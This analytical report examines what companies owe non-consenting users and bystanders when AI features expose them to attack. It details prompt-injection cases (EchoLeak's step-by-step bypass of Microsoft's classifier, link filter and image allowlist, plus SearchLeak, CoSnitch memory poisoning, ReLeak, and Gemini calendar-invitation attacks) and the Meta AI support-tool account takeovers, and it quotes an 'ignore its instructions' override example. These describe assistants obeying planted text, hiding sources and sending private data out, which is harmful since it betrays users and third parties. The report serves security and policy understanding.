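# What Companies Owe Users Who Never Opted In When Added AI Features Create Security Risks

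## What counts as exposing users who never opted in?

Companies are adding AI assistants to email services, office software, operating systems and customer support that people already use. Suppose a customer signed up ten years ago just to send and receive email, and the service now adds an assistant that reads the inbox, summarises long threads and drafts replies. Before, a stranger who wanted to do damage by email usually had to persuade the customer to do something, such as click a link or type a password into a fake page. Now the assistant also reads the stranger's message, and text in it can act as instructions to the assistant.

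OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a possible attack in which a user asks an AI agent to answer overnight emails, and one of them contains text that misleads the model into finding bank statements in the mailbox and sending them to the attacker. That user chose to give an agent access to the inbox, but other people face the same danger without having chosen anything. The company may have switched the feature on for them, the feature may be able to reach their accounts even though they never used it, or their letters and documents may be in the mailbox of somebody who uses it.

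### The basic terms

The attack in this example is a *prompt injection*, in which text that the AI reads, such as an incoming email, steers it into doing what the attacker wants. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to the way language models work. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it firmly separates the company's instructions from the material it is processing. For example, a recruiter's system might tell a model to score CVs. A candidate with no login to that system can hide a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the interview, and the model may comply.

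Emails, documents and calendar invitations can all carry such lines, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that the attack may succeed without any input from the user, which would make it a *zero-click attack*. David C thinks a complete fix may never come, and Gavish, who works on AI security at Google, writes that this is not the kind of problem one "solves" and moves on from. As of November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers make significant use of the technique.

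An *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker can try to get into a system or take data out of it. The glossary definition from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes points where an attacker can cause an effect on the system. That addition matters for assistants because the stranger in the email example never logs in to anything and only influences software that already has the customer's access to the mailbox.

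How much damage such influence can do depends on what the software can do. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or changing account settings, as well as producing text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* acknowledges that the term is not settled, but gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. It warns that every added tool makes an agent both more capable and more exposed. CyberScoop reports a hypothetical case in which an attacker causes harm without stealing any data. The user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email while drafting it and sends a letter of resignation instead.

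Here, a *deployer* is the company that puts an AI feature into a service people use, whether or not it built the underlying model. The Frontier Model Forum uses the word the same way when it refers to "deployers who serve it to users". The EU AI Act uses it more narrowly. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. A company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name is a "provider".

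Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, an email company that offers its customers an assistant under its own brand is a provider, even if another firm supplied the model. An accounting firm whose staff use that assistant is a deployer, while a private customer who uses it for family letters is neither. A company that builds an AI support agent and runs it on its own help desk can be both provider and deployer. A recital of the Act acknowledges that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer, but the two labels classify businesses and do little to identify those people.

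A company can introduce a feature in two ways. An *opt-in* feature stays off until the user turns it on. A *default-on* feature is active unless the user turns it off, and some default-on features can't be turned off. Calling a feature default-on doesn't imply that the company did anything wrong. Email companies, for example, filter spam without asking each customer first, and few customers would want to be asked.

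### Three groups of exposed people

A *user enrolled by default* is one for whom the company switched the feature on. Wen, a litigator, recounts on the blog Inside Class Actions that plaintiffs in a lawsuit over Gemini, Google's AI model, claimed Google had first required Gmail users to opt in and later enabled the feature by default. Such users can still turn the feature off, but only if they know that it exists and where the setting is. The deployer could easily have asked them first, since it shows them a screen every time they log in.

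A *reachable account holder* is a person who never used the feature but whose account the feature can read or change. The victims of the 2026 Instagram account takeovers are an example. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), outsiders gained control of their accounts by exploiting an AI-assisted recovery tool to reset the passwords. An off switch that only hid the tool from account holders would have been little use, because the attackers were the ones using it. The switch would have had to stop the tool from acting on the account at all. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, did keep intruders out. The company could also have asked these people for their consent, because they all had accounts with it.

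A *bystander* is a person whose data sits in someone else's account. Suppose the email customer's brother once sent her a scan of his passport so that she could book a flight. He may use a different email company and avoid AI altogether, but if an attacker's message gets her assistant to collect identity documents, it will collect his passport too. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models protect such personal information, calls this situation *interdependent privacy* and quotes earlier research saying that someone's privacy can be violated through other people, possibly without that person noticing. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes the same point about attacks, noting that an agent that processes a colleague's email may leak a third person's data.

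Researchers have paid bystanders less attention than users. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that serve one person but end up involving others. They define a "non-user" as someone who does not operate the assistant but becomes involved through information about them, sensors around them, or the assistant's output. Across the risks they catalogued, they counted 123 roles played by other people. In 100 of these, the person dealt directly with an assistant or with somebody's use of one, for instance by sharing the assistant or receiving messages it had written. Only 8 concerned people who were involved because somebody else's data contained information about them. These figures reflect what researchers have studied and do not estimate how often bystanders are harmed.

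| Group | What choice did the person have? | Would an off switch help? | Who could have asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User enrolled by default | To turn the feature off, if they knew about it | Yes, from the moment they use it | The deployer |
| Reachable account holder | Usually none over the feature itself | Only if it puts the account beyond the feature's reach | The deployer |
| Bystander | None over the other person's assistant | Only if the other person uses it | The account owner, or the platform that carries the conversation |

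The account owner can ask a bystander such as her brother for consent, but she can hardly ask everyone who has written to her in ten years. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that imitate a person from their chat history, therefore looks to the messaging platform. If assistants are to reach shared archives at all, the platform can notify the other party, honour a refusal for that conversation and withdraw access later. This works best when both people use the same platform. With email, they may use different providers, so the service that adds the assistant may know only the brother's address, and sending a consent request to every such address would look a lot like spam.

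One person can also belong to several groups at once. A customer who was enrolled by default can turn off her own assistant, but the messages she sent to friends are still in their mailboxes, where their assistants can read them.

### How "the user agreed" can fail

Deployers can often point to some form of agreement, but an agreement can exist on paper without the user having decided anything. A company may put the permission in terms of service that a customer accepted years before the feature existed, or on a settings page that the customer has no reason to visit. The complaint against Google, as the National Law Review reports it, alleges that the setting was on by default while its text still read "When you turn this setting on, you agree". If so, the text describes an act that the user never performed. Google has denied any wrongdoing.

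By contrast, OpenAI says that when a user connects ChatGPT to another app, it explains which data ChatGPT may access, how it may use that data, and what risks could arise, including attempts to steal the data. Someone who reads this and goes ahead has made their own decision about the risk, even if it is a poor one.

In other cases, someone else opted in for the user. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview setting in Windows that lets agents work on the computer in the background. The setting is off by default, and only an administrator of the device can turn it on. Once on, it applies to every user of that device, including other administrators, so the rest of the household or office gets the feature without opting in. Microsoft recommends that people understand the security implications before enabling an agent, including the risk that malicious content in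 documents can override the agent's instructions. A standard user who didn't enable the setting may never have seen that advice.

The administrator's consent carries some weight. An employer who owns the computers has a legitimate say in what runs on them, and its security staff may judge the risk better than most employees could. Users can also keep some control. In newer preview builds, Windows by default asks the user before an agent opens files in six common folders such as Documents and Pictures, and the user can choose never to allow it. But the administrator's consent shows only what the administrator was willing to risk. According to Microsoft's page, agents can also open any folder that is open to all signed-in users, so an agent working for one family member can reach files that another leaves in a shared folder.

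The bystander has agreed to nothing. The brother with the passport never accepted the email company's terms, and his sister's consent covers only her own affairs. A defender of the company could argue that he gave up control of the scan when he sent it, since his sister was free to print it or show it to a travel agent, and software that sorts her mail seems similar. That argument has some force when the assistant only reads the message, but it does not cover what an attacker does next. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use a theory called contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms concern who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what conditions it may travel. A passport sent to a sister for a flight booking comes with fairly clear conditions, and forwarding it to a criminal breaks them,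 whatever one thinks about software reading the mail.

### Security risks and privacy complaints

People discussing assistants that read email mix up security risks and privacy complaints. A *security risk* is the danger that an attacker gets in, takes data out or makes the system act. A *privacy complaint* is an objection to the company itself reading the data, and it can arise without an attacker. NIST's *Getting Started* guide to its privacy framework shows the two as overlapping circles. According to the guide, managing cybersecurity risk helps with privacy but is not sufficient, because privacy problems also arise without any security incident.

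The Gemini lawsuit, *Thele v. Google*, was a privacy complaint alleging that Google was using Gemini to "access and exploit" its users' emails and other records, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). The claims, as Reuters and Wen describe them, don't involve a hacker. In July 2026 Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case, with permission to refile, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Gemini had affected their own data. In the Instagram case, by contrast, the problem was that strangers could now get at the victims' messages, which Meta had held all along.

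The two grievances are easy to confuse because both start from an assistant with access to the whole mailbox, but they need different remedies. A promise never to train models on customers' mail may satisfy someone who objects to the company reading it, but it does nothing to stop a stranger's email from steering the assistant. Better defences against prompt injection protect the mailbox from the stranger without reducing how much the company reads. The available remedies also depend on who is affected. Judge Wise observed that the plaintiffs could remove any risk of future harm by disabling the feature, which is a reasonable thing to tell a Gmail user. The brother with the passport has no setting that would let him do this.

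When a company's AI feature exposes people to attackers, what does the company owe those who never chose to use it? Does it owe the same to a customer who could have switched the feature off, an account holder whose account the feature could reach, and a bystander who has never dealt with the company?

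## How does an added AI feature open new ways into accounts and data?

An inbox holds both private messages and messages from strangers. When a customer asks an AI assistant a question, the assistant searches the mailbox for relevant messages, copies them into one text with the question, and has a language model continue that text. If the search returns a stranger's email, it may end up in the same text as a bank statement, and the model may follow instructions in the email as if the customer had typed them.

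An attacker can steal data this way only if the assistant can read private data, reads text that the attacker can write, and does something that carries data to a place where the attacker can collect it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the programmer Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and says a dozen products had already shown the same kind of leak.

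The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An assistant that could read only the stranger's email could leak only what the stranger had written. One that could read only the customer's own notes would never encounter the planted instructions. And if the assistant's output could not leave the customer's screen, the assistant might show her the bank statement, but the stranger would get nothing.

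An email assistant is not much use without access to private data and incoming mail, so a company can't easily remove either. That leaves blocking the routes by which data can get out, which are surprisingly hard to spot. For example, to display a picture in the assistant's answer, the browser requests it from an internet address, and whoever runs that address sees the request. If the assistant has written the text of a private email into the address, they see that text too.

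All this concerns theft. To commit sabotage, such as sending the unwanted resignation letter, an attacker only needs to put text where the assistant will read it and to find an action worth triggering.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long called this the *confused deputy* problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Suppose a records clerk with a key to the archive receives a letter asking for copies of the staff files. If the clerk sends them, the letter writer gets the files without having a key or entering the building. The locks have still worked as designed, because they only keep out people without a key, and the clerk has one.

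Ravia (2025) draws a similar comparison from traditional computing in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the discoverers' report that Willison was commenting on. Some programs run with high privileges even when a low-privileged program calls them, and the caller can abuse this to reach things it could not access on its own. In Ravia's comparison, the outside email is the low-privileged program and the language model is the privileged one.

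Passwords and access permissions help little here because the assistant has permission to read the mailbox, so doing so sets off no alarm. The damage can reach everything the victim can access. In an office, that usually includes shared documents, letters from customers and chats with colleagues, which contain many other people's data.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, can search an employee's mailbox, stored files, the organisation's internal sites and Teams chats to answer the employee's questions. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the security start-up Aim Security, worked out how an outsider could extract data from it by sending a single email. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and Fortune (2025) described it as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

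The email looked like ordinary office correspondence and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Its instructions read like requests to the human recipient. It was also long and covered many staff topics, from onboarding to leave of absence. Copilot looks for passages related to the employee's question, so an email this broad has a good chance of being retrieved whatever the employee asks. Once Copilot had retrieved it, the instructions directed Copilot to put the most sensitive information it had at hand into a web address.

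Microsoft had prepared for attacks of this kind. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, trace how the attack got past one safeguard after another:

- A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions. It missed this email, which seemed to be addressed to a person.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link and overlooked a less common one. At this stage the attack already worked, but only if the employee clicked the link.
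- The researchers replaced the link with a picture, which the browser tries to load by itself, so no click was necessary. A browser rule stopped this at first, because it allowed pictures only from a list of approved addresses.
- One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any other address on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker.

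The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have noticed only what looked like a broken link or image.

Each of these safeguards stopped a simpler version of the attack, so it would be unfair to say that Microsoft had done nothing to prevent it. But each one guarded against a particular form of the attack, and the researchers could keep trying other forms until one worked.

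The term "zero-click" slightly overstates how little EchoLeak required of the employee, who did not have to open the email or click on anything. Reddy and Gujral's description assumes that the employee at least occasionally asks Copilot something during normal work, because the question makes Copilot fetch the email. An employee who never used Copilot would not have set off this attack. A user enrolled by default who ignores the feature therefore has some protection, at least until the company has the assistant run unprompted, for example by placing a summary above every incoming message. Ignoring the feature does not protect bystanders, since their emails are exposed whenever the account owner asks a question.

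BeyondMachines, a security advisory service, rates EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it on 11 June, and said that it had affected no customers. Nothing suggests that a criminal ever used it. Ravia said that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack, which makes it harder to argue for leaving the matter to user choice. Even an organisation that read every warning and configured Copilot carefully could have avoided the exposure only by not using the assistant.

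### Three more leaks from Copilot

The next Copilot flaws let attackers get instructions in and data out by different routes. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis described one that began with a link instead of an email. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that the link led to Microsoft's genuine site and contained a search query. Copilot treated the query as instructions, so clicking the link had the same effect as typing the attacker's request. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of a picture. Microsoft's filter for making such pictures harmless ran only after the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the picture. This time the approved service that carried the data out was Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

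SearchLeak also shows how an attacker can use stolen data to take over an account. Mailboxes often contain password reset links and one-time security codes, which other services send on the assumption that only the owner will read them. An attacker who obtains such a code in time may be able to enter an account unrelated to Microsoft or AI.

Published severity ratings for this flaw vary widely. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because it judged that no user interaction was needed. Varonis called it critical, and TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* gave it 10 out of 10. The scores are useful for deciding what to repair first, but a court or regulator should be careful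 about treating any single score as a measure of the danger to users.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another one-click attack, this time on the consumer version of Copilot. After the victim clicks a link, Copilot runs the attacker's request and sends the results out by visiting a web address. Copilot could read a person's Gmail only if that person had connected it. Otherwise, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, the attack could reach only what the victim had shared with Copilot in earlier sessions. In this case, choosing not to connect an account did protect the person who made that choice, but again it did not protect people whose mail was in someone else's connected account.

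CoSnitch included a second route, which planted a lasting instruction in Copilot's memory rather than stealing anything immediately. If the user asked Copilot to summarise a web page prepared by the attacker, hidden text on the page could write the instruction. Changing the password would not remove the instruction, because it was stored with the user's Copilot settings. The user had to find the memory page and delete the entry by hand. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited them in the meantime.

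The most recent case, ReLeak, comes from the team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs because the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented three new zero-click chains on 3 December 2026. All of them start with an email that the victim never opens, and they become active when the victim next asks Copilot an ordinary question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, lists the exits:

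- Copilot put confidential data into the address of a picture, and Bing fetched it.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link loaded with data, and Microsoft's own background processing later followed the link. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that this worked even after the chat had ended.
- Copilot ran a small program that sent the data straight out. The program ran in a closed-off environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocks outgoing traffic. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a score of 8.6.

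Copilot's ability to write files and run code made it more useful, but each ability also created another way for data to leak. Data had already leaked through Bing in SearchLeak, which Microsoft patched only weeks before Cato AI Labs began reporting the new flaws on 29 July. Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They sell AI security products and so have a reason to say this, but the record of the past eighteen months gives their claim a fair amount of support.

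Cato AI Labs built the ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot as research. It reported them to Microsoft by 20 August and published them after Microsoft had finished the fixes on 15 November. The full headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) could easily suggest a criminal campaign, because it mentions a "new ReLeak campaign" to steal data from victims. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) and Punto Informatico both report no known thefts, but they aren't independent confirmations because both rely on the same BleepingComputer article. Faisal also reports that Cato knew of no affected customers.

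### Calendar invitations and Gemini

The problem extends beyond Microsoft. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. Anyone who knows a person's email address can send them an invitation, and its title can hold a short instruction. When the user later asked Gemini about the day's meetings, it read the instruction in the title.

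The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, all on their own accounts. In some, they extracted emails or meeting details. In others, which needed no private data, they deleted calendar events, turned on a boiler, opened the windows of a flat and started a video call that filmed the user. Opening the windows would also affect anyone else living in the flat, even if they had never spoken to Gemini.

These attacks did not require anyone to click a suspicious link. The researchers still reserve the term "zero-click" for attacks that need no interaction at all, and they count asking about today's meetings as "standard interaction". On their scale, EchoLeak and ReLeak would fall into the same class.

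The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. That June, Google asked them to include a statement in which it said it had added several defences, such as extra confirmation before sensitive actions and better detection of planted instructions. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", which is right in the sense that the researchers had attacked only themselves, but odd because they had filmed the attacks working on a product people were using.

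### Who had switched the features on?

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak all involved the business version of Copilot. An employer normally decides whether staff get it, so here too someone else has opted in for the user. Windows Central's headline about EchoLeak was *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. "Default configuration" here means how Copilot was set up in organisations that had it, not that Microsoft had switched it on for everyone.

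| Attack | Found by | Did the victim have to click? | Fixed | Who switched the feature on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Labs | No, but had to ask Copilot something | May 2025 | Normally the employer |
| Gemini invitations | Nassi and colleagues | No, but had to ask Gemini something | Defences added by June 2025 | Test on the researchers' own accounts |
| SearchLeak | Varonis | Yes, one link | Early June 2026 | Normally the employer |
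| CoSnitch | Varonis | Yes, one link | 18 August 2026 | The user, who had to connect the email account |
| ReLeak | Cato AI Labs | No, but had to ask Copilot something | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | Normally the employer |

These cases therefore can't show that default-on features are easier to attack than opt-in ones. The attack works the same way in both. A default changes how many accounts meet all three conditions at once, and how many of their owners know about it.

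### How often does it happen?

Each of these demonstrations proves that an attack path existed in a product people were using, so prompt injection works outside the laboratory. The demonstrations do not show how many people have been harmed.

The risk ratings don't fill this gap, because their likelihood scores measure how easy an attack would be, not whether anyone has tried it. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They calculated likelihood by scoring six factors from 0 to 3 and taking the average. The factors are the equipment, skill, opportunity, inside knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, and how much the victim has to do. Suppose a layperson could prepare an attack on a laptop in an afternoon and launch it at any time, needing only the victim's email address and for the victim to ask the assistant an everyday question. By these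 criteria, the attack would score 3 on four factors and 2 on the other two. That averages about 2.7, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". After taking possible defences into account, the researchers lowered the risks to between very low and medium.

For EchoLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak, the discoverers or Microsoft said they knew of no victims, and Taler names none in writing about SearchLeak. But such thefts are hard to notice. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction for Copilot to hide its source, and Varonis points out that the outgoing request in CoSnitch looked like any other web page fetch by Copilot. Microsoft runs the servers, so it is more likely than an outside researcher to know of any victims, but it also has an interest in reporting none. The 2026 Instagram takeovers did have victims, but those attackers did not plant text in anyone's mailbox.

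In 2026, Google searched an archive of the public web for planted instructions, the broadest count of real attempts so far. The archive gathers 2 to 3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that the team looked for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. Google says many of the hits were false alarms from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

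The remaining attempts were mostly unsophisticated. Website owners had played pranks on AI systems, tried to keep them away or tried to improve their own search rankings. A small number of pages tried to make an AI send out data. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used that research on a large scale. As daily.dev summarises the findings, malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a fast rise for three months, though from a low level.

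*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026), a separate study, also concludes that such text is already on the web. It describes a growing tension between automated AI systems and the sites they draw on, which fits Google's finding that some of the planted text comes from site owners who don't want AI on their pages.

Neither study shows how common these attacks are in email. A web archive contains public pages, while EchoLeak, ReLeak and the Gemini invitations all began with a message to one person. Google also left social media out of its scan. A criminal with a working attack on a mailbox assistant would be unlikely to post it on a public website, where Google could find it. The companies that run the mailboxes could count these attacks much more accurately, because the messages pass through their systems and they already run classifiers that look for planted instructions.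 Users would learn far more from regular public figures on how many such messages arrive and how many get through than from another severity score.

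## What happened when Meta's AI support tool could reset Instagram passwords?

In the spring of 2026, criminals broke into Instagram accounts through an AI support tool run by Meta, Instagram's owner. They opened a chat with the tool, claimed that somebody else's account was theirs, and asked for access. They may have entered as many as 20,225 accounts. The owners of those accounts could be harmed even if they had never used the tool.

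### A tool for people who were locked out

Meta built the tool because people who lost access to their accounts struggled to get help. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*, published on 4 December 2025, Meta conceded that its support "hasn't always met expectations" and said it was testing an AI assistant that could help with account recovery, at first only on Facebook.

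The wider launch followed on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) said the assistant could take actions as well as answer questions, and typically responded in under five seconds. The listed actions included resetting passwords, though Meta wrote that these actions would reach Instagram "in the future". Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada.

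Helping people who can't log in is the risky part of account support. They haven't shown that they know the password, as a logged-in customer has, and anyone can type a username. The company therefore needs some other proof that they own the account before it resets the password.

### How the takeovers worked

Pro-Iranian hackers released a video of the method on Telegram. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker first used a VPN to make their internet connection appear to come from near the target's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset, chose to chat with the AI assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which the attacker could use to reset the password.

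The request was simple. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes a message in which the attacker gives the target's username and a new email address, asks the assistant to link the two, promises to send the code and says thank you. The method's success has some outside confirmation. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch checked the hacker's mailbox shown in the video and found that it had received the code.

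The security code went to an email address the attacker had just provided, so it proved only that the attacker could read that mailbox. Sending the code to the address already on file would have tested whether the person asking could read the account owner's email.

Sometimes Meta's systems also asked for a video selfie. The attackers then reportedly ran the victim's public Instagram photos through an AI video generator and submitted the result. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* takes this detail from a security blog, The CyberSec Guru. Meta does not mention it in its letter to the authorities.

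Some of the attackers wanted publicity and others wanted money. They defaced the account of John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also took short usernames, which collectors buy. Krebs on Security reports that the names the hackers said they had hijacked were allegedly worth more than half a million dollars on resale. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* explains that thieves used to have to trick the owner or bribe someone at a phone company to steal such names. Someone hacked the old Obama White House account, but Meta disputes that they used this method.

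### What Meta told the authorities and the victims

Meta wrote to state attorneys general on 5 June. In its letter to Nebraska, the company said it had discovered the vulnerability on 31 May in an AI-assisted recovery tool called High Touch Support. Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". But because of a bug in "a separate code path", the system did not check whether the email address the requester gave matched the one on the account, so it sent reset links to strangers' addresses when it should have refused.

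Meta says it disabled the tool the same day, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts again. It did not know what, if anything, the intruders had read. They could have accessed contact details, dates of birth, posts, private messages, activity history and linked services.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives the figure of 20,225 accounts. Meta counted an account if someone had reset its password through the tool, it did not have two-factor authentication, and an intruder had probably got in. The figure is an upper bound because, as SecurityWeek notes, some of the people Meta counted as intruders may have been the real owners using the tool as intended. However, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security) reports it as "at least" 20,225.

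But the bound counts only accounts and leaves out the bystanders, whose private messages to the victims could now be read by whoever had taken the account. If each account held messages from ten other people, there would be about 200,000 bystanders, minus any overlap. Meta planned to notify the account holders, but neither its letter nor its later notice mentions telling the people who had written to them.

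Account holders learned less than the attorneys general did. In early June, Instagram warned users about suspicious activity and asked them to reset their passwords (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Meta's fuller explanation, *Notice of security incident* (2026), is dated 12 June, while Maine's listing gives 19 June as the day users were notified. In the notice, Meta dates the abuse from 17 April to 31 May and warns that intruders may also have reached connected Facebook and Threads accounts. Meta blames "a bug in our account recovery system" and never mentions AI, so a victim who had only this notice could not have known that an AI tool was involved.

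### The disputed facts

The figure of 20,225 affected users is more likely to be a worldwide total than a US one. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) applies it to the US alone, but Maine's listing gives it as the total number of people affected, without limiting it to the US. The state figures also suggest that a US-only total is unlikely. Meta reported 30 affected users in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 1% of the US population. At that rate, there would be about 6,700 victims nationwide, a third of the total. This isn't proof, because valuable accounts may be more common in California or New York than in Nebraska.

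Meta says the abuse began on 17 April, presumably the date of the first suspicious reset in its records. Quartz (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that people were discussing the flaw on Telegram as early as March. Both can be true, since people may discuss a flaw for weeks before anyone uses it. Even so, hackers seem to have been discussing the flaw for about two months before Meta found it.

**When Meta fixed it.** The Decoder reports that Meta shipped an emergency fix on the evening of Friday 29 May. If so, Meta knew about the problem two days before 31 May, the discovery date it gave to attorneys general. The earlier date seems to come from The CyberSec Guru, a blog that Krebs on Security also cites for a patch "over the weekend". Meta says the abuse continued until 31 May, so any fix on Friday did not stop it. Meta had an interest in a late discovery date, but it would be taking a considerable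 risk by giving the authorities a false one. The 31 May date therefore has better support.

It is less clear whether the takeovers ended then. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the issue, but more users reported losing their accounts on Tuesday, according to The Next Web. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* repeats hackers' claim that Meta had only removed a button and left the system behind it reachable. Meta says it removed the faulty code, and people who sell stolen accounts have a reason to say their method still works. Some of the later reports may have come from users affected by the password resets Meta was forcing at the time as part of its repairs. The Decoder also mentions a second method, through Facebook's recovery process, that was reportedly still open, and some of the later victims may have lost their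 accounts that way.

**Sources disagree about whether the attackers got past two-factor authentication.** The Decoder reports that they bypassed it entirely, and CPO Magazine reports that some victims said the same. Meta says that accounts with two-factor authentication were safe from this attack. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers also said their method failed against any account that had it switched on, which is fairly convincing because they had every reason to boast.

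Part of the disagreement may be about wording. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address allowed the hackers to complete "two-factor authentication". That seems to refer to the code emailed during the reset. Two-factor authentication usually means a later check, when someone tries to log in with the new password. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* adds that attackers could request resets even on protected accounts, so the owners of those accounts might have received alarming messages without losing access.

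In a claim that remains unresolved, Jane Manchun Wong, a software researcher who used to work at Meta, reported losing a secondary account to an attacker even though it had two-factor authentication. Android Authority places this after Meta's announced fix, so the attacker may have used another method.

Two-factor authentication is a precaution that users have to switch on themselves, and Meta advised the victims to do so. Its absence is a weak reason to blame them, because someone who goes without it mainly accepts the risk that a thief will learn or guess their password, not the risk that Meta will send a stranger a link for setting a new one.

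### Was the AI at fault?

Meta says the fault lay in ordinary software that failed to compare two email addresses, while most of the press blames a chatbot that gave away accounts on request.

Meta's explanation has considerable merit. Comparing two addresses takes a line or two of conventional code and doesn't require a language model. A plain web form with the same bug would also have let attackers enter their own address and receive the link. Their simple messages support the explanation too, because they don't seem to have had to persuade the assistant to break any rule.

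The Decoder calls the attack a prompt injection at its core, but it also uses the term "confused deputy", which fits better. The tool had the authority to reset passwords and used it for people who had no right to the accounts. "Prompt injection" fits loosely, since the attackers' text did get an AI to do what they wanted. In the attacks on Copilot, however, the model mistook a stranger's email for a request from the user. Here the request did come from the person using the tool, and the tool misidentified that person.

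The Decoder proposes a fixed check that the AI cannot skip, such as a confirmation sent to the original email address or to a device the owner has already verified. This is conventional access control, so the critics and Meta largely agree about what was missing, even though they describe the cause differently.

Meta's explanation is weaker where it says that the tool "functioned as intended". This is true only if "the tool" means the chat alone. Suppose a bank never connected its identity card reader, so its night clerk opens safe-deposit boxes for anyone who asks. The bank can truthfully say that the clerk followed the procedure, but the bank designed that procedure and customers had trusted it with their valuables.

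The AI probably also made the bug more damaging. It answered within seconds at any hour, so attackers could work quickly through a long list of accounts. If intruders entered all 20,225 accounts, they averaged about 450 a day for six weeks. Human staff might have noticed that an unusual number of locked-out customers wanted to use email addresses Instagram had no record of.

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers also talk human support staff into giving them access, and that AI bots help just as readily. The Next Web is therefore too generous to human agents when it says that one would have verified the person's identity. A person who could reset any password with no system checking the request would also be a risk.

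On the available evidence, this was an access-control failure that an AI tool made easy to find and quick to exploit. Without seeing the code, outsiders can't rule out that Meta left some of the checking to the language model. If it did, Meta also chose to give a job that needed a fixed rule to a system that users can persuade.

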